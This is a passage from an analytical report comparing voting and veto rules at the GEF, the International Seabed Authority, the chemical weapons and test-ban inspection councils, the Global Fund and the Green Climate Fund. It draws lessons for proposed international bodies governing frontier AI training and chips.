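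### The Assembly and the chair

The GEF's plenary, the Assembly, opened its eighth meeting in Samarkand on 4 June 2026. It elected its chair by acclamation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 June 2026* (2026). The Assembly meets only every four years and mostly reviews the GEF's general policies, although it must approve any change to the Instrument.

The Assembly cannot put an amendment to a formal vote, so one participating state can block any amendment, including a change to the 32 seats or the two majorities. An amendment takes effect once the World Bank and the two UN programmes adopt it. It does not need separate acceptance by national governments, unlike the IAEA amendment that has been waiting since 1999. In 2023 the Assembly approved changes that allowed the GEF to serve a new treaty on marine life in the high seas, but members have kept the 1994 division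 of seats.

The chief executive chairs Council meetings jointly with a member whom the Council elects, and the elected post alternates between recipients and non-recipients. The two members for countries in transition count as non-recipients for this purpose, so each group has 16 members. Under the earlier rules, the elected chair served for a single meeting and could not vote (GEF, 2021). The elected co-chair now serves for a year but still cannot vote, so that member's alternate acts for the constituency.

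The co-chair helps prepare the agenda, and any member can add an item with 14 days' notice. Documents for regular meetings go out at least four weeks in advance, compared with 72 hours for most papers at the IAEA. All participating states can observe ordinary Council meetings, and the GEF publishes recordings. A recipient state without a seat can therefore check what its representative did, which is much harder for a state that is not on the IAEA Board.

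The rotation of the chair can still be delayed. In December 2025 the Council extended its Australian co-chair's term until the June 2026 meeting, which postponed the recipients' turn. At the December meeting, the chief executive also stepped down and the Council appointed an interim replacement. The GEF's website has since listed Diego Mesa Puyo as chief executive. The Council has more control over this post than it did in 1994, when it could appoint only someone the World Bank and the two UN programmes had jointly recommended.

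A new working group is considering the GEF's structure, oversight and range of donors, and the next Council meeting is due in January 2027. Giving recipients more seats would still only increase their influence over how the GEF uses its own money. Recipients can help to block a grant or a spending policy, but the Council has no authority over power stations, mines or factories in donor countries. A fund that gave excluded states access to computing power or AI services could adopt the GEF's two majorities, but they would not apply to a frontier training run that a rich state funded on its own.

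## Treaty councils of the 1990s: who has to assemble the majority

In the 1990s, governments designed the GEF Council and three other councils with very different default rules. The council of the International Seabed Authority may have to accept a mining plan that most of its members oppose. An inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, whereas one under the nuclear test ban treaty needs a majority's approval. In each council, only the side that opposes the default outcome has to find votes.

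### Four chambers on the seabed council

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any state's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals there the common heritage of humankind, but industrialised countries objected to its mining provisions. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994).

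A second agreement that month rewrote the provisions. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions (note to United Nations, *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). The agreement divides the ISA Council's 36 seats into five groups (Official Journal of the European Communities, *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI*, 1994).

| Seats | Who qualifies | Voting chamber |
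|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed | Consumers |
| 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Investors |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals, including at least two developing states | Exporters |
| 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as island or landlocked states | Developing states |
| 18 | States elected for geographical balance | Developing states, if the member is one; otherwise none |

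One of the consumers' seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in November 1994. That was the United States, which has not joined the Convention and so does not hold the seat. No other country can claim it, because the date is fixed.

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any one chamber can still defeat it. With all 36 members voting, 13 can block a proposal on the overall count. In the four-member investor chamber, three states could defeat a proposal that the other 33 Council members supported.

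Developing states gain much less from having a chamber, because theirs is larger. If they held 12 of the 18 regional seats, their chamber would have 18 members, and ten of them could block a decision, only three fewer than they would need without a chamber.

The ISA's plenary, the Assembly, cannot bypass a blocked Council. On any matter that the Council also deals with, the Assembly must base its decision on a Council recommendation. If the Assembly rejects the recommendation, it can only send it back to the Council.

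### Mining plans that stand unless the Council rejects them

Anyone who wants to explore or mine the international seabed must submit a plan of work to the ISA. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the Council elects, examines the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. The Council must approve a recommended plan unless it votes to reject it. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

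Rejecting a plan requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in each of the four chambers. If 34 members vote to reject a plan and two of the four investor states vote to keep it, the plan stands, because the other two investors are not a majority of their chamber.

If the Commission had not recommended the same plan, the plan's supporters would need 24 votes to approve it if every Council member took part, and they would have two. The Council's members and their opinions are the same in both cases. Only the Commission's recommendation differs, and 21 of its 41 members can decide that if all of them vote.

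The 1994 Agreement also limits how long states can delay mining by failing to agree on rules. The Convention requires the Council to adopt those rules by consensus, so one member can block them. But a state whose company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan using whatever provisional rules and general principles exist.

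Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,500 people, made such a request in 2021. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a complete set of rules, according to Mongabay's *Deep-sea mining meetings conclude after stalemate on key agenda items* (2023). The non-profit Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) warned that the voting rule could force the Council to approve a mine without mining rules, even if the vast majority of members objected.

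The mine has not opened, and the Council failed again to finish the rules in July 2026. It will resume work in March 2027. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Those of the 46 on the Council can delay the rules, but they then risk having to consider an application under weaker rules.

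Exploration plans go through the same approval procedure, and the ISA had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). But The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that no company had applied to the ISA to mine commercially by October 2026. So nobody yet knows whether the Council would let a mine go ahead that most of its members opposed.

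### An application to Washington

In March 2025, during a Council session, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that it would ask the United States instead of the ISA for permission to mine. A 1980 US law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license seabed mining in international waters. The application covers many of the areas where the company's other subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts.

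The ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said that any unilateral mining would violate international law. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) calls the American law valid domestically but disputed under international law. In July 2025 the ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company was still meeting its contractual obligations.

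Two of the subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, then took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It was the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the judges allowed the inquiry to continue but ordered the ISA to respect the companies' right to due process.

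Two days later, the Council took up NORI's request to extend its exploration contract. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council "shall" approve an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission had found that NORI met the test and had recommended a five-year extension (International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026)).

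Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith because the American application included data that NORI had collected under its ISA contract. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, asked the Council to take a few more days to consider the request (DSCC (2026)). France, Germany and several other states said an extension should not prejudge the inquiry. The Council granted the extension during the July session, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports no formal vote.

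The company can now seek permission from both the ISA and the United States. The Council followed its procedures in keeping the extension separate from the inquiry, and members that disliked the American application had little legal room to refuse it an extension. But the Council also gave up a chance to make the company choose between them. It could still act on the inquiry's findings, and campaign groups have urged it to suspend or terminate contracts where necessary.

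By early November 2026, the United States had not authorised the company to mine. In July it told the Council that it had only announced that it had received applications. In September, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the company's exploration application without releasing the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

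Developing states could lose a share in seabed mining as well as a vote. The ISA reserves some areas for its own mining arm, the Enterprise, which is supposed to give them that share. Applications made outside the ISA overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of these areas. The African Group, China and Russia were among those that expressed concern in July, but they cannot reject these applications because the Council does not receive them.

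To make the Convention acceptable to industrialised states, the 1994 Agreement gave them strong protection inside the Council and reserved a seat for the United States. The United States still did not join, and the concessions continue to bind the states that did. A leading AI developer's government could bypass a council for frontier AI just as easily by staying out of the treaty.

The ISA still matters to the company, which asked for its contract to be extended and went to court over the inquiry. An ISA contract gives the company exclusive rights that other members recognise, and it may also want a fallback if the American route fails.

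### Stopping or starting an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its parties, has a 41-member Executive Council. It allots the seats by region and, as a rule, gives some of them to the states with the largest chemical industries in their region.

Any party to the treaty can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the Council 12 hours to stop it. Three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, must vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members don't vote to stop it.

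The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, leaves it to the states that want an on-site inspection to assemble a majority. Under the treaty text, reprinted in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the planned 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and preparations would stop unless at least 30 members voted yes.

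| | Chemical weapons treaty | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 to stop it | 30 to start it |
| Members needed to protect the accused state | 31, who must all vote to stop it | 22, who need only not vote yes |
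| The same, as a share of the council | 76% | 43% |
| The same, if accuser and accused both have seats | 31 of the other 39 | 20 of the other 49 |

The last row excludes the accuser and the accused, since neither can vote under either treaty. If both have seats on the test ban council, this helps the accused state, which then needs only 20 other members instead of 22. On the chemical weapons council it makes protection harder, because the accused state still needs 31 votes but has fewer members to get them from.

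Under the test ban treaty, an accused state can block an inspection if 22 of the 51 council members withhold their support. If the treaty used the chemical weapons rule, 39 members would have to vote to stop the inspection. The accused state would need to win over 17 more members and persuade all 39 to side with it openly. Giving a friendly region three or four more seats would make far less difference than changing the voting rule.

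The IAEA board's recent votes on Iran suggest how these rules would work in practice. On a board of 35, the test ban treaty's threshold would be 21 yes votes. The two censures of 2024 and the finding of non-compliance in June 2025 received only 19 or 20, so they would have failed, while the two resolutions of 2026 would have passed. Under the chemical weapons rule, stopping a measure would have taken 27 votes against it, and none of the five drew more than three. The comparison is rough because those votes were not about starting an inspection, and governments that abstained might have voted differently if their abstentions had counted.

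### How the burden shifts during a test ban inspection

The threshold of 30 votes is a concession to the accusing state. The test ban council would normally need two-thirds of all its members, or 34, for a decision of substance. If that rule applied to inspections, 18 members could block one, rather than the 22 needed under the lower threshold. After an inspection began, what happened in the absence of a majority would vary from one decision to the next.

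| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | No inspection | 30 |
| Continue after the inspectors' progress report | The inspection continues | 26 |
| Allow drilling | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | No extension | 26 |
| End the inspection early, as the inspectors recommend | The inspection ends | 34 |

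An accused state with exactly 22 allies on the council could block an inspection. If two of them changed their minds and the inspection began, the remaining 20 could not stop it after the progress report, which is due within 25 days of approval. They also could not prevent drilling if all the other members voted for it. The accused state would therefore have its best chance of stopping the inspection in the first four days, before inspectors had seen anything.

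The council would also have little time to study the evidence. Once the organisation's Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation, the state has up to 72 hours to provide one. If the request took six hours to reach the state and the state used all 72, members would have about 18 hours to consider the explanation before the deadline.

They would at least have a common source of evidence. A request must be based on data from an international network of monitoring stations, a state's own technical intelligence, or both. Every party can see the network's data, so a small state would rely less on powerful allies for information than an elected member of the IAEA Board does.

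### Seats for the capable and for those waiting

Each of the six regions would fill at least a third of its seats on the test ban council mainly according to states' nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty. A region could also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts, its technical experience and its contribution to the budget. If each region's third is rounded up, at least 20 of the 51 seats would be filled this way.

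One more seat in each region would go to the state that had waited longest for a turn, with ties broken by alphabetical order. The treaty also lists every state under a region, so every state would have a route to the council, unlike at the IAEA, where some states have none.

Both treaties give every party the same formal right to request an inspection and the same duty to accept one. An excluded state could therefore ask for an inspection of a nuclear-weapon state, which it cannot do on the IAEA Board. A state under inspection may still protect sensitive sites and information unrelated to the treaty. Under the chemical weapons treaty, it can also offer inspectors alternatives to full access.

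If the test ban council considered an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it could charge the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and bar it from the council for a time. The chemical weapons council can consider charging a state that makes an abusive request. These penalties discourage harassment, but they may also deter a poor state from challenging a powerful one on good but incomplete evidence.

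Neither voting rule has much of a record. The chemical weapons treaty came into force in 1997, and no state requested a challenge inspection for at least the first 25 years. The right to request one may have deterred some violations, but it is unclear whether members would let an inspection of a major power go ahead by staying silent.

The test ban council does not exist yet because the treaty is not in force. The treaty cannot take effect until 180 days after every state listed in one of its annexes has ratified it, so any one of those states can keep the council from ever meeting.

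## The Global Fund and the Green Climate Fund: equal blocs of seats, 2002 to 2026

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries. The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries. Both funds balance donors and recipients by giving each side half the voting seats on the board, whereas the GEF does so by counting states and contributions separately.

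The Global Fund needs two-thirds of each half of its board to pass a decision. The Green Climate Fund at first required every board member to agree, which let one government stop a project that all the others wanted.

### Ten seats on each side

The Global Fund calls its two sides donors and implementers. Implementers receive and spend the grants. As of December 2026, its *Members* list divides the 20 voting seats as follows.

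| Group | Seats | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 8 | Governments: the United States, Britain, France and Germany with one seat each; Japan and South Korea; Canada, Switzerland and Australia; the European Commission with Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain; and Point Seven, a group that includes Sweden and Denmark |
| Donors | 2 | Private foundations; the private sector |
| Implementers | 7 | Recipient countries, grouped by region |
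| Implementers | 3 | Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from developed countries; NGOs from developing countries; communities affected by the three diseases |

Each seat has one vote. The United States therefore has the same vote as the private foundations, whose member works for the Gates Foundation.

The seats for recipient countries do not always go to government officials. In December 2026, a deputy minister from South Africa and a minister from Nigeria held the two African seats, but an independent consultant represented Latin America and the Caribbean, and a health manager from a theatre company represented the Western Pacific.

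Another eight members have no vote. They include the Board's chair and vice-chair, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. These organisations know a great deal about the three diseases, but on the Board they can only comment. Some donors also lack a vote and share a seat called Additional Public Donors, which Qatar currently holds. South Korea became a voting donor after the Board meeting of February 2026 and now shares a seat with Japan, so the balance between the groups did not change.

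### Four votes out of ten

A normal Board decision needs two-thirds of each group. If all ten members of a group vote, that means seven yes votes, so four members (10 − 7 + 1) can defeat the proposal. Four implementers or four donors can therefore block a proposal that the other 16 Board members support. If the Board instead needed two-thirds of all 20 votes, blocking would take seven members.

However, the two-group rule makes proposals harder to pass. If every pattern of yes and no votes were equally likely, a proposal would pass about 3 per cent of the time under this rule, compared with about 6 per cent under a single two-thirds count.

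The seven recipient countries can form the implementers' majority without the three members who represent NGOs and communities, but only if all seven agree. Those three members are one vote short of a blocking minority, and the two African governments are two votes short.

Lambin, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism*, argue that the two-group system gives donors, including foundations and drug companies, significant power to veto what recipient countries want. They are right, but the system gives implementers the same power over donors. They also count only five seats for recipient countries, when there are seven. Their evidence about the resources members need to use a seat well is more persuasive.

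### Choosing an executive director in 2026

A paper for the Board's February meeting set out detailed rules for choosing the next executive director in 2026 (Global Fund, 2026). A nomination committee first reduces the field to four or five finalists. Board members then rank them in a secret ballot, giving five points to their first choice, three to their second and one to their third. The finalist with the fewest points drops out, and the Board votes again until one candidate remains. Each round counts the whole Board's points together, without separate totals for donors and implementers.

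The last candidate then faces a yes-or-no vote, which normally needs two-thirds of each group. If the candidate falls short, the Board lowers the threshold in three steps. The table assumes that all 20 members vote.

| Stage | Yes votes needed | Who can defeat the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 10 in each group | 4 members of one group |
| 2 | 14 of 20, including at least 6 in each group | 5 members of one group, or any 7 members |
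| 3 | 14 of 20 | Any 7 members |
| 4 | 11 of 20 | Any 10 members |

Four implementers can veto a normal decision, but they can only delay the appointment of a director. They can block a candidate at the first stage, but they need a fifth implementer to do so at the second and seven votes at the third. Neither group can appoint a director alone, because the last stage requires 11 votes and each group has ten.

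The Board approved these steps in 2017, before that year's selection. If it had waited for a deadlock, members would have judged each proposed solution by which candidate it helped. Any board that needs a head but gives two groups a veto could use the same method. It would suit an AI agency, where a long vacancy might leave nobody with the authority to order inspections.

On 28 October 2026 the Board appointed Mark Dybul, an American doctor who had led the Fund from 2013 to 2017, as Executive Director (Global Fund, 2026). Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, names the four finalists he defeated, including the Tanzanian diplomat Joyce Msuya, and cites unnamed sources who said he had strong backing from the US administration.

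The United States had only one of the 20 votes. At the first stage, Dybul would have needed six more donors and seven implementers. American support may still have influenced members that depend on US aid, but the secret ballot makes it hard to tell. Secrecy also makes it harder for a powerful donor to punish a member for its vote than on the IAEA Board, where governors normally vote by show of hands. But it also prevents the 20-odd governments that share an African seat from checking how their representative voted.

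### Two seats for 47 countries

The seven seats for recipient countries follow the WHO's six regions, with one extra seat for Africa, according to *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*. Sub-Saharan governments have two seats, one for Eastern and Southern Africa and one for West and Central Africa.

These two seats represent 47 countries, according to *It is time to increase Africa’s governmental representation on the governing board* (Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues, 2025), a commentary in BMJ Global Health. In 2023 those countries accounted for 71 per cent of the Fund's allocations but had 10 per cent of the Board's votes. They also had 95 per cent of the world's deaths from malaria, 60 per cent of those from HIV and 33 per cent of those from tuberculosis.

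*Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* divides each seat's vote by the number of countries that share it, which gives Nigeria 0.23 per cent of the Board's votes, Burundi 0.25 per cent and the United States 5 per cent. The calculation shows how crowded the African seats are, but a shared vote does not really divide equally. As with the IMF's constituencies, some members may have much more influence over their representative than others.

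Sharing a seat is hardest when the countries want different things. The African Constituency Bureau's *The African constituencies are requesting two additional voting seats* compares South Africa and South Sudan, two members of the Eastern and Southern African constituency. When the Board discusses the market for medicines, South Africa wants help for its own drug manufacturers. South Sudan has almost no such industry. It would rather build institutions that the Fund trusts to manage grants, because only UN agencies had managed them there. A single speaker can mention both concerns, but may have to choose between them when the Board votes.

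### The campaign for a third seat

African members first raised the question of more seats in 2014. The Board soon dropped it and asked them for a clearer case and more evidence. Essie (2023), in *How to improve Global Fund governance*, publicly renewed the argument in November 2023, calling for two more seats. The title of the Bureau's document also asks for two, but its text asks for "at least one", which became the usual request.

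From October 2023 to July 2024, members discussed the proposal outside formal Board meetings. Nalugala and colleagues report that the reaction was lukewarm and that nobody formally put it to the Board. Many members did not want to change the Board shortly before the Fund asked donors for money. Donors and civil society groups worried about the Board's balance and suggested that the African constituencies make better use of the seats they had.

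Civil society's objections mattered because NGOs and affected communities belong to the implementers' bloc. A third African seat would reduce their share of its seats, and they often compete with governments for grants. Nalugala and colleagues suspect that both donors and international NGOs were protecting their interest in how the money is distributed. That is plausible, but some NGOs may also have feared that ministers would neglect groups that their countries' laws punish, such as gay men or drug users.

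Other critics told the Bureau that Africans already had a voice through the civil society seats, or through the Eastern Mediterranean seat, which includes North Africa. The first point has some merit, since the member for affected communities in December 2026 worked in South Africa. The Bureau replies that civil society cannot speak for the governments that make health policy and run public health services. It adds that North Africa has different health problems, and that Middle Eastern countries are unlikely representatives of Africa.

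The BMJ article was meant to supply the evidence that earlier critics had asked for. It draws on a longer report commissioned and funded by Supporting Health Initiatives, a group at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Garrett Wallace Brown of the University of Leeds led the research with experts from Britain, South Africa and Kenya, according to the university's *Stronger African voice needed on global health bodies*. The report concludes that better representation makes programmes better suited to local conditions, more sustainable and more likely to have national support.

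The article argues that health programmes work better when countries feel they own them, and that another Board seat would increase that ownership. Much of the evidence that Nalugala and colleagues cite concerns the first claim. The second is harder to prove because a Board seat affects clinics only indirectly, and much of what countries control depends on how the Fund pays its grants. Only 57 per cent of the money allocated to Africa from 2023 to 2025 went through public financial systems. More African members could press the Board to raise that share, but one more vote would not be enough to raise it.

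If fairness requires that those most affected by a decision have a reasonable say in it, two votes for Africa, where the Fund does most of its work, look like too few, whether or not a third would improve results. Robyn Hayes-Badenhorst, SHI's founder and a co-author of the article, acknowledges in Wits University's *At least one more governmental seat for Africa* (2025) that one seat may not seem a big change.

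In December 2026 sub-Saharan Africa still had two government seats on the Global Fund's board. The IMF had added a third African director two years earlier. That decision was probably easier because the new director brought no additional votes, whereas a new Global Fund seat would normally carry a full vote.

### What a third seat would change

If the Board gave Africa an eleventh implementer seat, a two-thirds majority of the group would take eight votes, so four members (11 − 8 + 1) could block a decision. The three African governments would then need one ally to block instead of two. If the Board added two African seats, making 12, the majority would still be eight, but blocking would take five votes, so the four African governments would again need one ally. The second extra seat would therefore not make blocking easier, but they would need one fewer ally for a two-thirds majority.

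Donors would lose little power if Africa got the seat. The Board counts each group's votes separately, so four of the ten donors could still defeat any normal decision, however many seats the implementers had. The concern about balance is stronger for votes that are not counted by group. In the last stage of choosing an executive director, a Board of 21 would need 11 votes, so the 11 implementers could appoint a director without any donor votes. The Board could give Africa the seat and still prevent this by keeping a minimum number of votes from each group.

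Giving Africa seats in proportion to its 71 per cent share of the money would have a much larger effect. Africa would hold about five of the seven recipient-country seats, enough to block any decision alone, and the other regions would share the remaining two. Recipients in Asia or Latin America therefore have reason to prefer a small increase in African seats, or none.

### The office behind the two seats

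The African Constituency Bureau, a small NGO designed in 2012, serves as the secretariat for both African constituencies. It helps members use their seats by analysing policy, coordinating positions among the governments and lobbying for them. Its address is at the headquarters of the African Union's public health agency.

A minister who joins the Board may have a full-time job at home, dozens of documents to read and more than 20 other governments to consult. Interviewees in *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* said that board members' short terms put them at a disadvantage. Staff in a permanent office can remember earlier bargains and explain them to the next minister.

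Lambin and colleagues interviewed eight current or former officials of three health funds and seven outside experts. They heard that recipients often lacked the resources to take part effectively. An official of Gavi, a vaccine fund, said that ministers on its board often talked only about their own country, not the region they represented. Gavi now pays for support to help them represent the other countries in their region.

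At the July 2026 Board meeting, the two African constituencies took common positions and held separate meetings with donors, foundations and civil society representatives. The Board approved a policy that lets countries use their own money to buy medicines through the Fund's purchasing system. The African members supported it as a voluntary option and argued that it should not undermine African purchasing schemes. The policy also lets eligible regional schemes use the system. The Bureau's account does not show whether the African members secured that provision or only welcomed it.

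Influence may come earlier, in the committees that prepare the Board's decisions. Nyobe (2026), writing for Aidspan, which monitors the Global Fund, calls the Strategy Committee the most important place for African influence and credits two African experts with shifting its policies. Changing a draft there is easier than finding four votes against it at the Board.

Nalugala and colleagues point out that better support does not replace a third seat, because a well-prepared member still has one vote. Support might matter even more on a board for frontier AI. Most health ministries employ people who understand malaria, but few governments could judge whether a developer's safety tests were adequate. A shared technical office would let a constituency of 20 countries hire specialists that none of them could afford alone.

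Even a well-supported member may not vote purely in its constituents' interest. The Global Fund's *Governance Performance Assessment* (2024) describes members as representing their constituency and owing legal duties to the Fund as a whole. A minister who wants to delay the budget to win more money for the region has to consider both the constituency's interests and the Fund's.

### Cuts that no vote could prevent

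Holding up the budget would have done little for recipients in 2025, when the Fund was so short of money that it had to take about $1.4 billion out of country budgets it had already allocated. The United States had frozen foreign aid and dismantled its aid agency that year. Wits University notes that Germany planned cuts too. Donors met that November to pledge money for the next period and eventually promised $12.64 billion, about 70 per cent of the $18 billion target.

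The Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026) describes what was left for the Board to decide in February 2026. Countries would receive $10.78 billion for 2027 to 2029, 9.3 per cent less than their budgets after the 2025 cuts. Together, the two rounds of cuts took away nearly a fifth of what countries had first expected for a three-year period.

Some constituencies said the reductions by major donors set a worrying precedent. The Board could respond only by deciding who would bear the shortage. It had allowed the Fund's staff to adjust the allocation formula, and they did so to limit the losses of the poorest and most unstable countries. They also moved about 1 per cent of the money to the most serious gaps in malaria programmes.

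African governments had particular reason to care about these decisions, because 73 per cent of the Fund's resources went to African countries from 2022 to 2025 (Global Fund, 2025). But as at the GEF, blocking the allocations would have delayed grants without making any donor pay more.

By contrast, earmarked funds and "catalytic" investments, which the Fund sets aside for chosen priorities, rose by 29.7 per cent compared with the original plans for the previous period. Implementers' votes count for less when money is earmarked, because the donor has already decided much of how it will be used.

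The Fund also expects countries to rely on it less. Sassmannshausen reports that 61 disease programmes in 35 countries are due to move from grants to domestic funding. Recipients may welcome the independence, but several constituencies warned the Board against abrupt reductions. The United States kept its seat and vote throughout these cuts.

### Twenty-four vetoes at the Green Climate Fund

Developed and developing countries each hold 12 of the 24 seats on the Green Climate Fund's board. Under the original consensus rule, any single member, donor or recipient, could effectively veto a decision. On the Global Fund's board, four recipients must act together to block one.

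In October 2018 the United States used this power against a Chinese project, a loan programme for clean energy, public transport and other urban investments in Shandong province. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* reports that the proposal returned to the board in early 2019 but was withdrawn. The board had also ended its July 2018 meeting without approving any projects.

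At the early 2019 meeting, members considered allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority. A decision would have required 16 of the 24 votes, so nine members could have blocked it. The developing-country and developed-country blocs would each have kept a veto, with three votes to spare. Only individual members and groups of fewer than nine would have lost theirs.

Developing countries were divided over a rule that let each of them stop the donors. Ronald Jumeau of Seychelles, speaking for small island states, said that slow decisions hurt vulnerable countries most. Ayman Shasly of Saudi Arabia opposed any voting system, arguing that it would weaken developing countries because board members' own governments would pressure them over their votes. He also rejected conditions on the money, telling developed countries that it was "something you owe to developing countries".

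The two men wanted different things from the same fund. A six-month delay to a project does great harm to a country whose coast is disappearing, but almost none to a country with little need of the fund's grants, which can use its veto to resist conditions or protect a principle. An individual veto is therefore worth least to the recipients that need the money most. Shasly had some reason for his fear, because donors might pressure members' governments, as the aid to Security Council members suggests. But consensus had not kept politics out either, as China had just found.

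Paul Oquist of Nicaragua, who had failed to broker a deal in 2018, suggested a compromise. The board could vote on projects, where a veto hurts one country, and keep consensus for policies, which bind everyone. An AI board could likewise vote on access to a shared computing centre and require consensus to change the treaty's limits.

In July 2019 the board adopted a procedure for voting when all efforts to reach consensus had failed. After that, a lone objector could no longer be sure of blocking a decision.

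### When a donor leaves

Some donors had tied their contributions to the voting question. Before the fund's 2019 pledging round, Japan and others indicated that their willingness to pay depended on the fund's performance. Lars Roth, the Swedish member, partly blamed the consensus rule for an 18-month delay in starting the round. This gave developing countries a financial reason to give up individual vetoes, though no guarantee that doing so would bring in more money. Germany and Norway had promised to double their contributions, while Australia and the United States had decided not to take part.

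In January 2026 the US Treasury announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Green Climate Fund and giving up its seat on the board. An American member could no longer object to a project like Shandong's, but the fund was also less likely to receive American money. The other 23 members could not have voted to prevent the withdrawal, whatever majority the board required.

The Global Fund's recipients are better protected against a single hostile donor than the Green Climate Fund's, because blocking a Global Fund decision takes four donors. Neither board can protect recipients against a donor that pays less. States that gave up frontier AI in return for money or computing power would face the same risk. The treaty could release them from their promise if that support stopped, but this would weaken the limits the treaty was meant to enforce.

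## Proposals and new institutions for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

No international board yet decides whether a company may train a frontier AI system. Researchers have proposed bodies that would make this decision, or would at least judge the governments that make it. Governments have created several international AI bodies, but these have much weaker powers than the proposed ones.

### A certificate for national regulators

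Two proposals from 2023 dealt more with the tasks of an international AI body than with voting in it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues) described four possible bodies: a commission of experts to assess risks, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Other countries could then refuse to trade in AI products with uncertified countries or to sell them specialised chips.

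*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models a similar idea on the nuclear regime. National regulators would oversee the developers in their own territory, and might eventually have to approve each frontier training run before it began. An International AI Agency would check the regulators and, like the IAEA, promote access to the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips.

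A country without a certificate would find it hard to buy the chips elsewhere. Belfield points out that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Few countries could afford a frontier training run, which Belfield expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. Even a country with no plans for one would need the certificate, though, because the same chips also run existing AI systems on a large scale.

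The value of a seat on such an agency's board would depend largely on who granted the certificates. If the staff did, the board might see only the results, as IAEA governors do with inspections. If a board of 35 had to approve each certificate by a two-thirds vote, 12 members could refuse one to any country, including the United States. A refusal could hurt American companies, which design many of the leading chips but depend on factories in Taiwan. But Taiwan and the other suppliers would have to obey the agency against American wishes, which seems unlikely. Belfield's chip agreement would build on existing export controls, and the United States is the main country behind them.

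The founding members would also have an advantage, because countries that joined later would probably find the first safeguards already written. Belfield suggests that the agency could grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, whose members in 2024 were the United States, nine of its allies and partners, and the European Union. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, in partnership with companies. Largely the same states could therefore set the agency's standards and train the most powerful systems.

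### A treaty with two decision-makers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote a much more restrictive proposal. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which their draft treaty defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They expect the restrictions to last for decades if necessary.

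Their draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

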